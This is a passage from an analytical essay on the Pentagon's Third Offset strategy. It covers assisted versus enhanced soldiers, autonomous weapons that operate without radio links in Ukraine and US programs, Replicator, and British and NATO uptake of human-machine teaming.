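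The CCAs have no combat record, so the wartime evidence comes from their predecessors. In 1944 the TDR-1 hit its targets more often than not while its controllers stayed at a distance, but nobody ran crewed attacks on the same targets for comparison. Apache crews used drones for years in combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Army valued the pairing enough to reorganize its scout units around it. Those drones flew where almost nobody could shoot them down, but the Air Force is buying CCAs to fly in airspace the enemy can defend.

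## Assisting soldiers and enhancing them

Pilots who lead drones need help keeping track of them, and infantrymen need help reading a map, watching a video feed and shooting at the same time. Robert Work's third building block was equipment for such people, and in December 2015 he limited it by asking for "assisted human operations, not enhanced human operations." Assistance means equipment that a person can switch off or take off, such as a heads-up display or an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that carries part of a load. Enhancement means changing the body or brain, for example with drugs, implants or edited genes. Work gave examples of assistance but did not define enhancement. Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue ‘Enhanced Human Ops?’ DepSecDef Wonders* (2015) understood him this way, and noted that the American military had so far upgraded soldiers' equipment but not their bodies or brains.

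Work said the Pentagon faced "a big, big decision" about whether it was comfortable with enhancement. He promised a broader debate but never explained what was wrong with enhancement. He also said adversaries were already pursuing it, which "scares the crap out of us, really," without naming a country, project or drug.

There is little public evidence for that claim, and the best-known items appeared after he spoke. In 2019 the analysts Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick described Chinese military writings that treat gene editing and brain interfaces as future sources of advantage. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested its soldiers in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced abilities, but he published no evidence. Work may have seen classified reports. The published record shows Chinese interest in the subject, which American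 military writers shared.

### Ten thousand headsets

The Army's largest attempt to assist soldiers was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Microsoft began adapting its HoloLens goggles for the Army in 2018, under a program worth up to $22 billion over ten years. The headset added night vision, and it displayed navigation data and the image from the rifle's sight over the soldier's view.

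In mid-2022 an infantry company at Fort Bragg tried version 1.0 of the IVAS headset. The company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment, and soldiers fired on three ranges with each, by day and by night. According to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, the company accomplished its missions better with its usual equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Soldiers also complained of trouble distinguishing friend from foe through the headset.

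Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache, eyestrain or neck strain. Citing an internal summary, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours. Three hours is about 4 percent of a 72-hour mission.

A prototype tested that March met the Army's target for the time between breakdowns serious enough to stop the system, but version 1.0 was less reliable a few months later.

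Few human-machine projects have been tested both with and without the new machine, as this one was, and the soldiers did better without it. But the trial involved only one company, which was new to the headset and knew its existing equipment well. DOT&E later wrote that, in its report on the trial, it had been unable to determine the headset's operational effectiveness.

The Army took delivery of nearly 10,000 headsets anyway, in two versions. The Pentagon's inspector general had warned in 2022 that the program had never set a minimum level of user acceptance. The decision not to issue the headsets came only after the Army had bought them all, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, puts the program's cost at about $1.8 billion and says the headsets will go into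 storage. That is roughly $180,000 per stored headset, including development.

Version 1.2 may have been better. The Army told Task & Purpose that its 400 or so prototypes had fixed the low-light and reliability problems well enough but cost too much to produce at scale. But the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that 1.2 did not adequately address users' complaints. No independent test can settle the disagreement, because the Army canceled the one scheduled for April 2025, the month it approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to the defense company Anduril, and DOT&E says the previous year's trials did not aim for realistic conditions.

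The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, started again with several companies. Anduril received $159 million and Rivet, a start-up, received $195 million to build prototypes. According to Anduril, in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), Army Rangers tried the company's first version that summer. The display weighs about 110 grams, and some tasks that had taken 21 button clicks now take two. But Anduril had already decided that its night attachment was the wrong design and was replacing it. Tests of the new design should begin in early 2027, and the Army might choose a producer in fiscal 2028. Anduril was still waiting for permission to release the Rangers' comments, so the published assessment comes from the manufacturer.

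By day, the soldier looks through clear glasses and can ignore what they display. With the new night design, he will see only a camera's picture on a screen, which puts him closer to the F-35 pilot, whose thinking starts from the computer's image. Anduril includes a control that clears the added information, but at night the soldier would still be looking at the camera's picture. The Congressional Research Service warns that an enemy who broke into such a system could make it misidentify people, and soldiers might then fire on their own side.

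Rivet's plans go beyond assistance. Terrill (2026) reported in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* that its chief executive wants a soldier to command an AI agent that commands robots and drones. A headset used that way belongs to Work's combat-teaming block, with the AI agent as an additional machine between the soldier and the robots.

### Suits and cockpits

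An exoskeleton has to save its wearer more effort than moving it requires. In a 2010 study at the Army's Natick laboratory, soldiers carrying loads used more oxygen with a prototype leg exoskeleton than without it. Lighter devices designed to do less have done better. In a 2016 experiment with only seven people, a soft suit from Harvard that pulls on the leg with cables cut the energy used in walking with a load by about 7 percent.

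US Special Operations Command began a much more ambitious project in 2013, the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS), which the press called the Iron Man suit. It was to combine an exoskeleton, armor, a helmet display, power and communications for the first commando through a door. The fifth prototype missed its deadline because of "complex subsystem interdependencies," a spokesman told Task & Purpose, and in February 2019 the command said the suit was not ready for close combat. Engineers kept developing the parts separately. The command turned its attention to what it called the hyper-enabled operator, a person with better information who could be a pilot or a commando, according to Breaking Defense's *SOCOM’s Iron Man Must Die, So Iron Man Spinoffs Might Live* (2019). According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, no country appears close to a combat exoskeleton after nearly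 60 years of military investment.

DARPA's cockpit program was much more successful. Unsure of its name, Work called it "Alice" in his speech, but he evidently meant ALIAS, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System. DARPA wanted a removable kit that would let existing aircraft fly with smaller crews. On 5 February 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter carrying Sikorsky's version flew for about 30 minutes at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard, avoiding simulated buildings. That October, an uncrewed Black Hawk carried cargo and blood supplies in Arizona.

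ALIAS, the most successful project in the assistance block, can fly without the pilot it was meant to assist. This is useful for supply flights, which would put a crew at risk for little reason. But the ALIAS flights don't show that one pilot with the system flies better than two without it, which is the comparison that matters for Work's idea of a team.

### Where the line blurs

Stimulant pills, which Work's speech didn't mention, count as enhancement if the word means changing the body or brain. American pilots had been taking them since the Second World War. The Air Force has issued dextroamphetamine, an amphetamine that crews call a "go pill," for long missions. In Army tests in the 1990s, it helped helicopter pilots keep up their performance through a night without sleep. The drug mainly restores performance lost to fatigue rather than raising it above normal. After two American F-16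 pilots bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar on 17 April 2002, killing four, defense lawyers argued that the pills might have impaired the pilots' judgment. The Air Force rejected that argument.

In 2018 DARPA announced N3, or Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, to connect the brains of healthy soldiers to machines without surgery. The agency wanted devices that could read from and write to 16 independent channels in 16 cubic millimeters of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds, and it suggested that soldiers might use them to control swarms of drones. Some of the six teams it funded kept all their equipment outside the skull, while others planned to put tiny particles into the body to carry signals to and from the neurons. None of the teams has announced a device ready for soldiers.

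Two tests for enhancement, whether something acts inside the body and whether the soldier can undo it, give different answers for these technologies.

| Technology | Acts on the body or brain directly? | Can the soldier undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headset or exoskeleton | No | Yes, by taking it off |
| Stimulant | Yes | Mostly, as it wears off, though it can be addictive |
| Brain interface worn outside the skull | Yes, if it sends signals in | Probably, but nobody knows the long-term effects |
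| Injected particles | Yes | Only if the body clears them |
| Surgical implant | Yes | Only by more surgery, and perhaps not fully |

*Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a study for the Pentagon published in 2019, covered the enhancements at the bottom of this table. It judged that enhancements to sight, hearing, muscle control and the brain, the last through a two-way data link, would be technically feasible by 2050 or sooner. The study expected demand for medical uses to drive much of the work, since a device that restores hearing may later improve it beyond normal. It advised the Pentagon to prepare legal and ethical rules and to counter the negative picture of enhancement in popular culture. The advice to counter that picture assumes that enhancing soldiers is acceptable, which was a question for the debate Work had promised.

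Others in the military used the words more loosely than Work did. In *The Role of the Human Operator in the Third Offset Strategy*, published in the Naval War College's journal, Biggs and Lee (2018) argued that "enhancing human performance" should be the strategy's ultimate goal. They meant displays, better data and training fitted to the individual, which Work would have called assistance or good management. They also wanted the services to select people using physiological and neurological measurements. This would not alter recruits' bodies, but it could require them to give the military a good deal of information about their brains. Work himself stretched "assisted" to include missile defense, robotics and uncrewed systems, according to Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation*.

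The British and German defense ministries largely dropped the distinction. Their joint paper of May 2021, *Human Augmentation*, defined augmentation as the use of science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. That definition covers wearable sensors and exoskeletons as well as drugs, brain interfaces and gene editing. The paper treated the person as a platform, the military's usual word for a vehicle or ship that carries equipment. It suggested that there may sometimes be a moral obligation to augment people, particularly to protect them, and argued that defense ministries shouldn't wait for others to settle the ethics.

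This is more candid than Work's approach because it discusses the stimulants already in use alongside the implants that worry people. But one continuous category also makes it easier to move from a headset to an implant without anyone having to take a "big, big decision." France drew a line much like Work's in December 2020, when its defense minister, Florence Parly, said yes to Iron Man's armor and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation.

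### Consent, reversal and competition

Soldiers can't refuse drugs the way patients can. The Air Force asked pilots to sign a form saying that they took go pills voluntarily, but it also warned them on the form that a commander could find them unfit for the mission if they declined. Pilots who wanted to fly therefore had a strong reason to sign. In the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon went further, obtaining a waiver that let it give troops certain protective drugs without their informed consent.

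A defender of enhancement can reply that armies order people to risk death, so ordering them to take a pill is a small thing by comparison. The reply has some force. The soldiers who got sick wearing the IVAS headset were also under orders, but they could take it off afterwards, whereas an implant would remain in a soldier's body after his service. Wounds also last, but the army tries to prevent them. It would owe a soldier more for an implant because it would have made that change on purpose.

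The Gulf War also shows how long that obligation can last. About 250,000 American troops took pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to protect them from nerve gas. In 2008, seventeen years after the war, a committee created by Congress concluded that the pills were one cause of the chronic illness many veterans reported. Other scientific reviews found the evidence insufficient. A brain implant would also need maintenance. Second Sight, an American company that made artificial retinas, stopped supporting them around 2020, leaving blind patients with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair. Atherton (2018), in *Soldiers will inevitably put devices in their bodies. Then what?*, warned that the Pentagon would also have to protect such devices from hackers.

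In a 2013 study of enhanced soldiers, Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney proposed a compromise. An enhancement would need a legitimate military purpose and benefits that outweigh its risks, and the services would have to keep the burden on the soldier small and seek consent where they could. The difficulty is that the services themselves would judge when they could seek consent.

Work feared, however, that a rival would go ahead regardless. If enhancement saved lives and won battles, refusing it would get American soldiers killed, and their consent might then be easy to get. This argument holds only if enhancement gives a large advantage that a latecomer couldn't copy. Nobody has shown an enhancement with a large advantage, and the drugs in use mostly keep tired people going. In the same speech Work said he didn't mind "fast followers" as long as the United States was a fast leader,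 and a country that held back on implants could also follow after some delay. Competition with rivals is a much stronger reason to research enhancement than to use it, because a country that has studied a technology can recognize it in an enemy and catch up sooner.

The Pentagon did continue its research. In January 2016, five weeks after Work's speech, DARPA announced a program to build a high-capacity brain implant and gave restoring sight and hearing as the main examples of its use. In 2017 it funded eight teams to test whether stimulating nerves with electricity could help healthy people learn skills such as foreign languages faster. N3 followed a year later. Work's distinction evidently didn't stop any of these programs, and it didn't end the projects it permitted either. IVAS failed because it made soldiers sick, broke down and cost too much, and TALOS failed because its parts wouldn't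 work together.

The Pentagon has not publicly said that it ever turned down a project for enhancing people instead of assisting them. The distinction between the two may have kept enhancement out of the Third Offset's spending plans, since Work listed only equipment, but he implied a stronger effect when he spoke of a decision still to come. RAND (2021) dates the Third Offset from 2014 to 2018, so the strategy ended the year DARPA announced N3.

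## Weapons that must work without a radio link

Operators cannot call back a missile that has flown out of radio contact. Robert Work's fifth building block of the Third Offset, which he called "semi-autonomous" on some occasions and "autonomous" on others, covered weapons that have to keep working without a radio link. The armed services call a place communications-denied if jamming, distance or terrain cuts the link between operator and weapon.

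The case for giving these weapons more autonomy has three steps:

1. An able enemy will jam radio links and satellite navigation.
2. A weapon that depends on either one will then miss or crash.
3. A useful weapon must therefore work without them, by carrying on toward a target that a person chose or by finding a target itself.

The argument from speed applies when a person is connected to the weapon but too slow. Without a radio link, the person may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision to the weapon.

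The war in Ukraine provides good evidence for the first two steps. In his December 2015 speech, Work reported that Russian jammers had turned Ukrainian artillery shells into duds by disabling their fuses. Russian jamming later made American weapons less effective too. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2023 that the GPS-guided Excalibur shell hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later.

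Jamming doesn't always work, though. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven jammers at once. The drone then flew 95 kilometers into contested territory, found a Russian air defense battery and sent back its coordinates for a rocket strike. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* reported that researchers attributed the bombs' improved accuracy to upgraded satellite navigation. The advantage shifts between jammers and the equipment that resists them, and no designer can count on having it when a war starts, so militaries still need weapons that can work without a radio link.

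### What the person decides before the link fails

When the link is lost, the operator can no longer steer the weapon or stop it, which removes two of the three roles Paul Scharre gave the human. The operator still fills the third role, moral agent, if he judged the attack before the link broke. A pilot who picks out a particular tank and loses contact with the weapon a few seconds later has made that judgment, and the weapon is carrying out his decision, so this is still centaur warfighting. If the weapon searches for and selects a tank itself, no person has judged that attack, and the human no longer leads.

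Robert Work might not have accepted this distinction, because he counted a ranked list of ship types as human control. But the person who writes the list can't know in advance what will be next to the ship.

Published descriptions of American weapons show several arrangements between these two cases.

| Weapon or project | What a person decides | What the weapon does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small Diameter Bomb without GPS | The place to hit | Navigates there |
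| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | The ship to attack | Finds the ship and tells it apart from others |
| Golden Horde bombs | A list of approved targets and tactics | Share out the targets and change plans in flight |
| CODE drones | The mission and its limits | Search together and keep to the plan |

The Small Diameter Bomb is the simplest case because a target such as a building doesn't move. A bomb that loses GPS falls back on sensors that measure its own motion, and small errors build up during the flight. Work didn't say how the Pentagon's modified version would correct them. In May 2024 Reuters reported that Russian jamming had caused many ground-launched Small Diameter Bombs to miss their targets in Ukraine. Those bombs may not have had the modification, but jamming was still defeating a weapon from the family Work had used as his example more than eight years earlier.

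DARPA and the Navy began developing the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) in 2009 to reduce reliance on GPS, data links and outside reconnaissance. The missile uses a sensor that detects ships' radars and an infrared camera that recognizes a ship's shape. The New York Times described a 2013 test in which the missile broke off contact halfway through its flight and then selected which of three ships to attack. The Pentagon called it semi-autonomous because people choose the target.

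Both descriptions can be right, because ships move. A missile flying at 880 kilometers an hour takes about 34 minutes to cover 500 kilometers. By then, a warship traveling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 32 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 3,100 square kilometers. A person has chosen the ship, but the missile has to identify it, and if it identifies the wrong one, it has in effect chosen its own target.

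The Air Force Research Laboratory's Golden Horde program linked Small Diameter Bombs by radio so they could coordinate in flight. The bombs chose from tactics that people had approved in advance, and the laboratory called them semi-autonomous because they could attack only targets on an approved list. In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs detected a GPS jammer and then found two higher-priority targets. A software-loading error kept the new commands from reaching the bombs' navigation systems, so they flew to a preset safe point instead. Tests with four and then six bombs followed in 2021. The preset point is a good answer to part of the problem, because a person had decided beforehand where to send a weapon that could not carry out its attack. The bombs still needed radio to communicate with each other, although a short link is harder to jam than a link to a distant aircraft.

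DARPA's CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) aimed to let one person supervise a group of drones that would find, track, identify and engage targets together. In tests in Arizona that ended in 2019, DARPA reported that the drones kept to the mission plan without live human direction after it cut their communications and GPS. With a working link, the supervisor can approve or reject what the drones propose. DARPA's public description is less clear about who approves an attack after the link fails. If the plan names only a type of target and an area, drones that follow it choose the individual targets themselves, which no longer fits the centaur model.

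### Locking on

Ukraine has used automated guidance much more than any published American program has. The fullest public account, Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Much of it concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Most carry an explosive that destroys them on impact.

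A Ukrainian drone pilot tends to lose control as the drone nears a valuable vehicle, because portable Russian jammers block radio signals within about 200 to 300 meters. Friendly jamming also interferes with Ukrainian drones, and a hill can block the signal even without jamming. Even with a good signal, the pilot may get the picture two or three seconds late, and a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour moves 22 to 33 meters in that time.

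Terminal guidance, also called last-mile navigation, takes over flying the drone for its final approach. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot watches an on-screen measure of signal quality. If jamming starts, he can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it is through the jamming. He then searches for a target in an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen and locks on. The software flies the drone into the point he selected, and he can make small corrections if the link is still working. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for $50 to $100 that draws a red square around the target when the pilot flips a switch. One algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone.

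These systems lock on from outside the jammer's range, so a person chooses the target shortly before impact. An FPV drone flying at 20 meters a second covers the last 300 meters in 15 seconds, while the LRASM in the example above might fly for half an hour without instructions. Both attack targets that a person chose, but a lot more can change in half an hour.

Long-range attack drones must instead cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometers wide along the Russian border. Some work out where they are by comparing the view below them with stored satellite and terrain data. A flight plan may contain more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission. People can plan an attack on a refinery in this much detail because it is a fixed target.

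Some Ukrainian companies are working on drones that find their own targets. The maker of ZIR, a guidance kit, says the software detects infantry, vehicles and artillery by itself and locks on from one kilometer away. It says users can also upload a mission to find and destroy targets in a specified zone without any communication. Another company, The Fourth Law, plans for a pilot to launch a drone and mark a point on a map, after which the drone would find a target, drop a bomb and return in radio silence. Bondar reports that humans in the Ukrainian forces decide whether to attack and that no system on the battlefield was fully autonomous. The companies' plans suggest that this could change once the technology works.

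### How firm are the hit rates?

CSIS reports that automated terminal guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, so it is unlikely that a single seller invented them. But people in a small industry may repeat the same numbers to each other, and some of them sell the product. The figures are estimates by people with experience, and no published flight data supports them.

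The gain depends on the success rate it is measured against. The same study reports that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. The software would multiply hits by 1.4 to 2.7 compared with the best pilots, and by seven or eight compared with a pilot who hits one time in ten. CSIS's summary, that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, fits a starting rate of 20 percent.

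The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. If half of all drones crashed or were shot down before the pilot could lock on, and 75 percent of the rest hit, the guidance would succeed 75 percent of the time but only 37.5 percent of launches would end in a hit. A hit may not destroy the target either, since users expect the software to strike somewhere on a tank but not at its weakest point.

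CSIS also says a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. A 12 percent hit rate already implies about eight drones per hit, and a 75 percent rate implies 1.3, so this isn't separate confirmation.

The Ukrainian government has since run a better-controlled test, which its Ministry of Defence reported in September 2026 in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Brave1 is the government's defense technology cluster. Drones from seven companies each had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in at most three attempts.

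A drone that hits 75 percent of the time would pass such a test about 84 percent of the time, so the CSIS estimate predicts about six passes out of seven. A drone that hits 20 percent of the time would pass only about one test in ten. The result supports the claim that the guidance works on a test range. But the companies brought their own drones, no enemy was shooting at them, and no pilots flew by hand for comparison, so the trial can't show how much the software improves on a good pilot at the front.

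Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports the ministry's claim that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. Because the claim is about the number of hits, the increase could come entirely from using more of these drones. Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In March 2025 Breaking Defense cited Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of that year's purchases to have AI guidance, which would have been about a million drones. In September 2026 the ministry still said that the technology needed to be scaled up. It also said that a person decides to use AI in a strike, which is true of a lock-on but doesn't specify how much the person knows about the target.

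### Drones on a cable

Both armies found a solution to lost radio links that does not require autonomy, contrary to the three-step argument. A fiber-optic drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and his commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The pilot keeps control until impact and can change his mind in the last second. Soldiers have steered antitank missiles through trailing wires since the 1950s.

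Russia began using fiber-optic FPV drones in large numbers in 2024, and they did serious damage to Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, found that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to making more fiber-optic ones. For example, footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armored vehicle and swerve away at the last minute.

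This is strong evidence that jamming does not force armies to remove the person. Both armies had strong reasons to want autonomous weapons and faced heavy jamming, yet for a time they chose to keep the pilot and change the link. The same choice is weaker evidence against autonomy in general, because the machine-learning drones of 2024 were early models and Ukraine has kept buying newer ones.

A spool with 10 kilometers of fiber-optic cable weighs more than a kilogram, which reduces the explosive a small drone can carry. The fiber can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot's full attention. For the war that Third Offset planners had in mind, the most important limit is range. Drones with 20 or even 40 kilometers of cable can cover the area behind a front line, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and American commanders would want their ships and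 bombers to fire from much farther away. The communications-denied argument for autonomy is therefore strongest for long-range attacks on moving targets, where a cable can't reach and the operator's information is oldest by the time the weapon arrives.

### Errors that nobody sees

Software can fail on the way to a target that a person chose, but the risks are greater when the software also chooses the target. Recognition software gets worse when the battlefield differs from the examples it was trained on. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness, dense cities, camouflage and decoys among the conditions that degrade it, and says developers must keep retraining it on new data. CSIS also claims that the software can see through decoys that fool people. Both claims can be true of different decoys, but an enemy will try new ones until something works.

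As with missile alarms, the share of false targets depends as much on the setting as on the software. Suppose a program recognizes 90 percent of military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with 90 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, it would on average mark 81 military trucks and half a civilian one. On a road with 2 military trucks and 98 civilian ones, it would mark 1.8 military trucks and 4.9 civilian ones, so nearly three-quarters of its targets would be civilian. Having a pilot pick out the truck avoids most of this problem because the software only has to follow it.

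Losing the link also means losing the ability to recall the weapon. In 1999 a crew used a working link to steer a bomb away from a Serbian church with three seconds left. With the link cut, a bomb locked on to the church would have destroyed it. If a weapon switches to finding its own targets when it loses contact, an enemy with a jammer can decide when that happens, and might deliberately do it near a village or a friendly unit.

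A specialist who expects such weapons to spread gave a similar warning in *Without GPS and constant communication*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. He said an operator could guide a drone to the right area, where it could search for and identify a target even without contact with the operator. But if a drone had to fly 200 kilometers alone, he said, an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

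The drone's video also shows people what it hit. If the video cuts out before impact, nobody knows whether the drone followed the right truck, and developers don't get the example they need to correct a mistake. Ukrainian units often fly a second drone to film the strike, which recovers some of this information near the front. A missile that has flown 500 kilometers usually has no second aircraft filming it. Hit rates are also less reliable as a result, since the flights most likely to go wrong have the worst records.

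Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that remote pilots also make mistakes, particularly when they are tired, under fire and watching poor video that arrives seconds late. If a pilot hits one target in eight, the other seven explosives land somewhere else. This argument is strong for terminal guidance, where software takes over the flying but the pilot still chooses the target. It is weaker for weapons that search for their own targets, because nobody has published a comparison of how often people and software choose the wrong target in battle.

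### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, the Pentagon's largest public attempt until then to buy uncrewed systems in bulk. The program aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them, by August 2025. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the systems included the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles and then dives on its target, and reportedly an uncrewed submarine made by Anduril. The Pentagon also picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control.

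By the deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems and put thousands more on contract, according to T.S. Allen, who had directed its first phase (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). The exact number delivered is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), which also reported supporters' view that the program's real success was changing how the Pentagon buys such systems. Hicks had promised systems in the field, though the contracts may well be good progress for a two-year program.

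The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether they had the range to fight a war in the Pacific, and listed their consistency with Directive 3000.09 among the issues Congress might examine.

In 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole program to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single office for uncrewed systems, which took over the group, and on 30 September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Two weeks later an official said a new Special Operations task force would absorb the group (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*). The Pentagon has outlined plans to spend nearly $55 billion on the group's work, though Congress had not approved the money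 by then. By comparison, Replicator's known requests and funding for 2023 to 2025 came to about $1 billion.

A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo makes the command responsible for building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity.

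Press accounts of the announcement, the letter and the memo mention no rule for what a weapon may do after it loses contact. A test that rewards hits under jamming would favor weapons that find their own targets, unless it also penalized hits on the wrong target.

An older rule, in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, covers part of this. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select and engage targets an operator hadn't already selected. That would keep enemy jamming from turning a drone into an autonomous weapon. But the rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so a developer who wanted a drone to search for targets on its own could design it as an autonomous weapon from the start and submit it for the Pentagon's review.

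## How Britain and other NATO allies took up the idea

Robert Work asked the NATO allies to join the Third Offset before it had much to do with centaurs. On 28 January 2015, nine months before his California interview, he appeared in Washington with General Jean-Paul Palomeros, who ran the NATO command responsible for new concepts and training. In the transcript of the event, Work and Palomeros (2015), *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, Work lists robotics and autonomous guidance alongside biotechnology and 3D printing, and his prepared remarks do not mention pairing people with machines.

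Work mainly asked the allies to specialize. Each was good at something, he said, and low budgets left little room for duplication. He wanted the alliance to work out who led in fields such as undersea technology, mine warfare or advanced missiles. His model was a workshop that Americans and Europeans had set up in 1975 to decide together how the second offset would work. He also expected Europe to need a different strategy from the Pacific, where the main problem was weapons designed to keep American forces at a distance.

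Palomeros cared most about command, shared information and intelligence. He worried that the United States might drift away from interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to work together. The moderator, Michèle Flournoy, described the danger as an America with "beautiful technologies" and no allies able to join it in a war. For example, a British frigate that couldn't connect to Work's learning network would gain nothing from it.

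In London that September, Work asked every NATO country for ideas as important as Follow-on Forces Attack, a 1980s plan to strike Soviet reinforcements behind the front with conventional weapons. He again urged the allies to avoid duplication, according to the Pentagon's report of the speech, *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting* (Cronk, 2015).

### Britain's version

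The UK Ministry of Defence set out Britain's own version of human-machine teaming in May 2018 in *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), which was meant to guide policy and the design of British forces up to 2035. The ministry described human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems" that can outperform an opponent. The note's lexicon defines automated and autonomous systems but not human-machine teaming.

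Work had claimed that a team would beat a person or a machine alone. The British definition instead compares the team with the enemy. That claim is easier to satisfy, because a team could beat its enemy even if its machine would have done better without the people. It is also harder to test, because researchers can run the machine alone in a laboratory but can't supply a real enemy there.

The ministry still used Work's evidence. It reprinted Kasparov's account of the two amateurs who had won the freestyle tournament thirteen years earlier, in 2005, and called chess a "cautionary tale about over-extrapolating when computers outperform humans." A few pages later, it noted in a footnote that DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached the highest level of chess in four hours by playing against itself. It did not discuss whether this weakened the lesson from 2005.

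In another footnote, the ministry says that British officers know the Third Offset best of several such programs, but that its core elements mirrored plans Russia and China had announced earlier. The ministry described a race in which the rivals were attempting much the same thing, and expected the side with the most effective human-machine team to gain the advantage. It did not repeat Work's hypothesis that authoritarian governments would drift toward total automation.

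Work's five blocks are kinds of technology, whereas the ministry organized its argument by time, in three overlapping phases. Machines first augment existing forces, then operate in parallel with them, and finally replace some of them. Most of Work's blocks fit this scheme.

| Work's block | What the ministry did with it |
|---|---|
| Learning machines | Treated them as the basis for the rest, with examples of how an enemy could fool them |
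| Human-machine collaboration | Adopted it, partly as a way to shrink headquarters |
| Assisted human operations | Gave them little attention; Britain and Germany took up the subject in their 2021 paper on augmentation |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Expanded it into a pool of machines that many operators could share |
| Network-enabled weapons | Gave them no separate place, though swarms and loitering munitions appear throughout |

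In one example of fooling a machine, researchers changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda in ways people couldn't see, and image-recognition software then identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

The ministry also said when its advice would stop applying, which Work had not done in his case for the centaur. The paper covers only narrow AI, meaning software built for particular tasks. The ministry wrote that its assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid" if machines approach the general ability of a human brain.

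### Which jobs people keep

Work's technical reason for keeping people in the team was that a thinking enemy keeps changing his strategy. The ministry used a more practical test of how easily someone could write the job down as rules. Accounting and reviewing legal documents are easy to automate by that test, while waiting on tables is hard. The last military jobs to be automated would be those that require judgment and versatility in cluttered places. The ministry's example was a soldier assaulting a city building, who has to open doors, climb ladders and decide whether a child holding a gun is a combatant.

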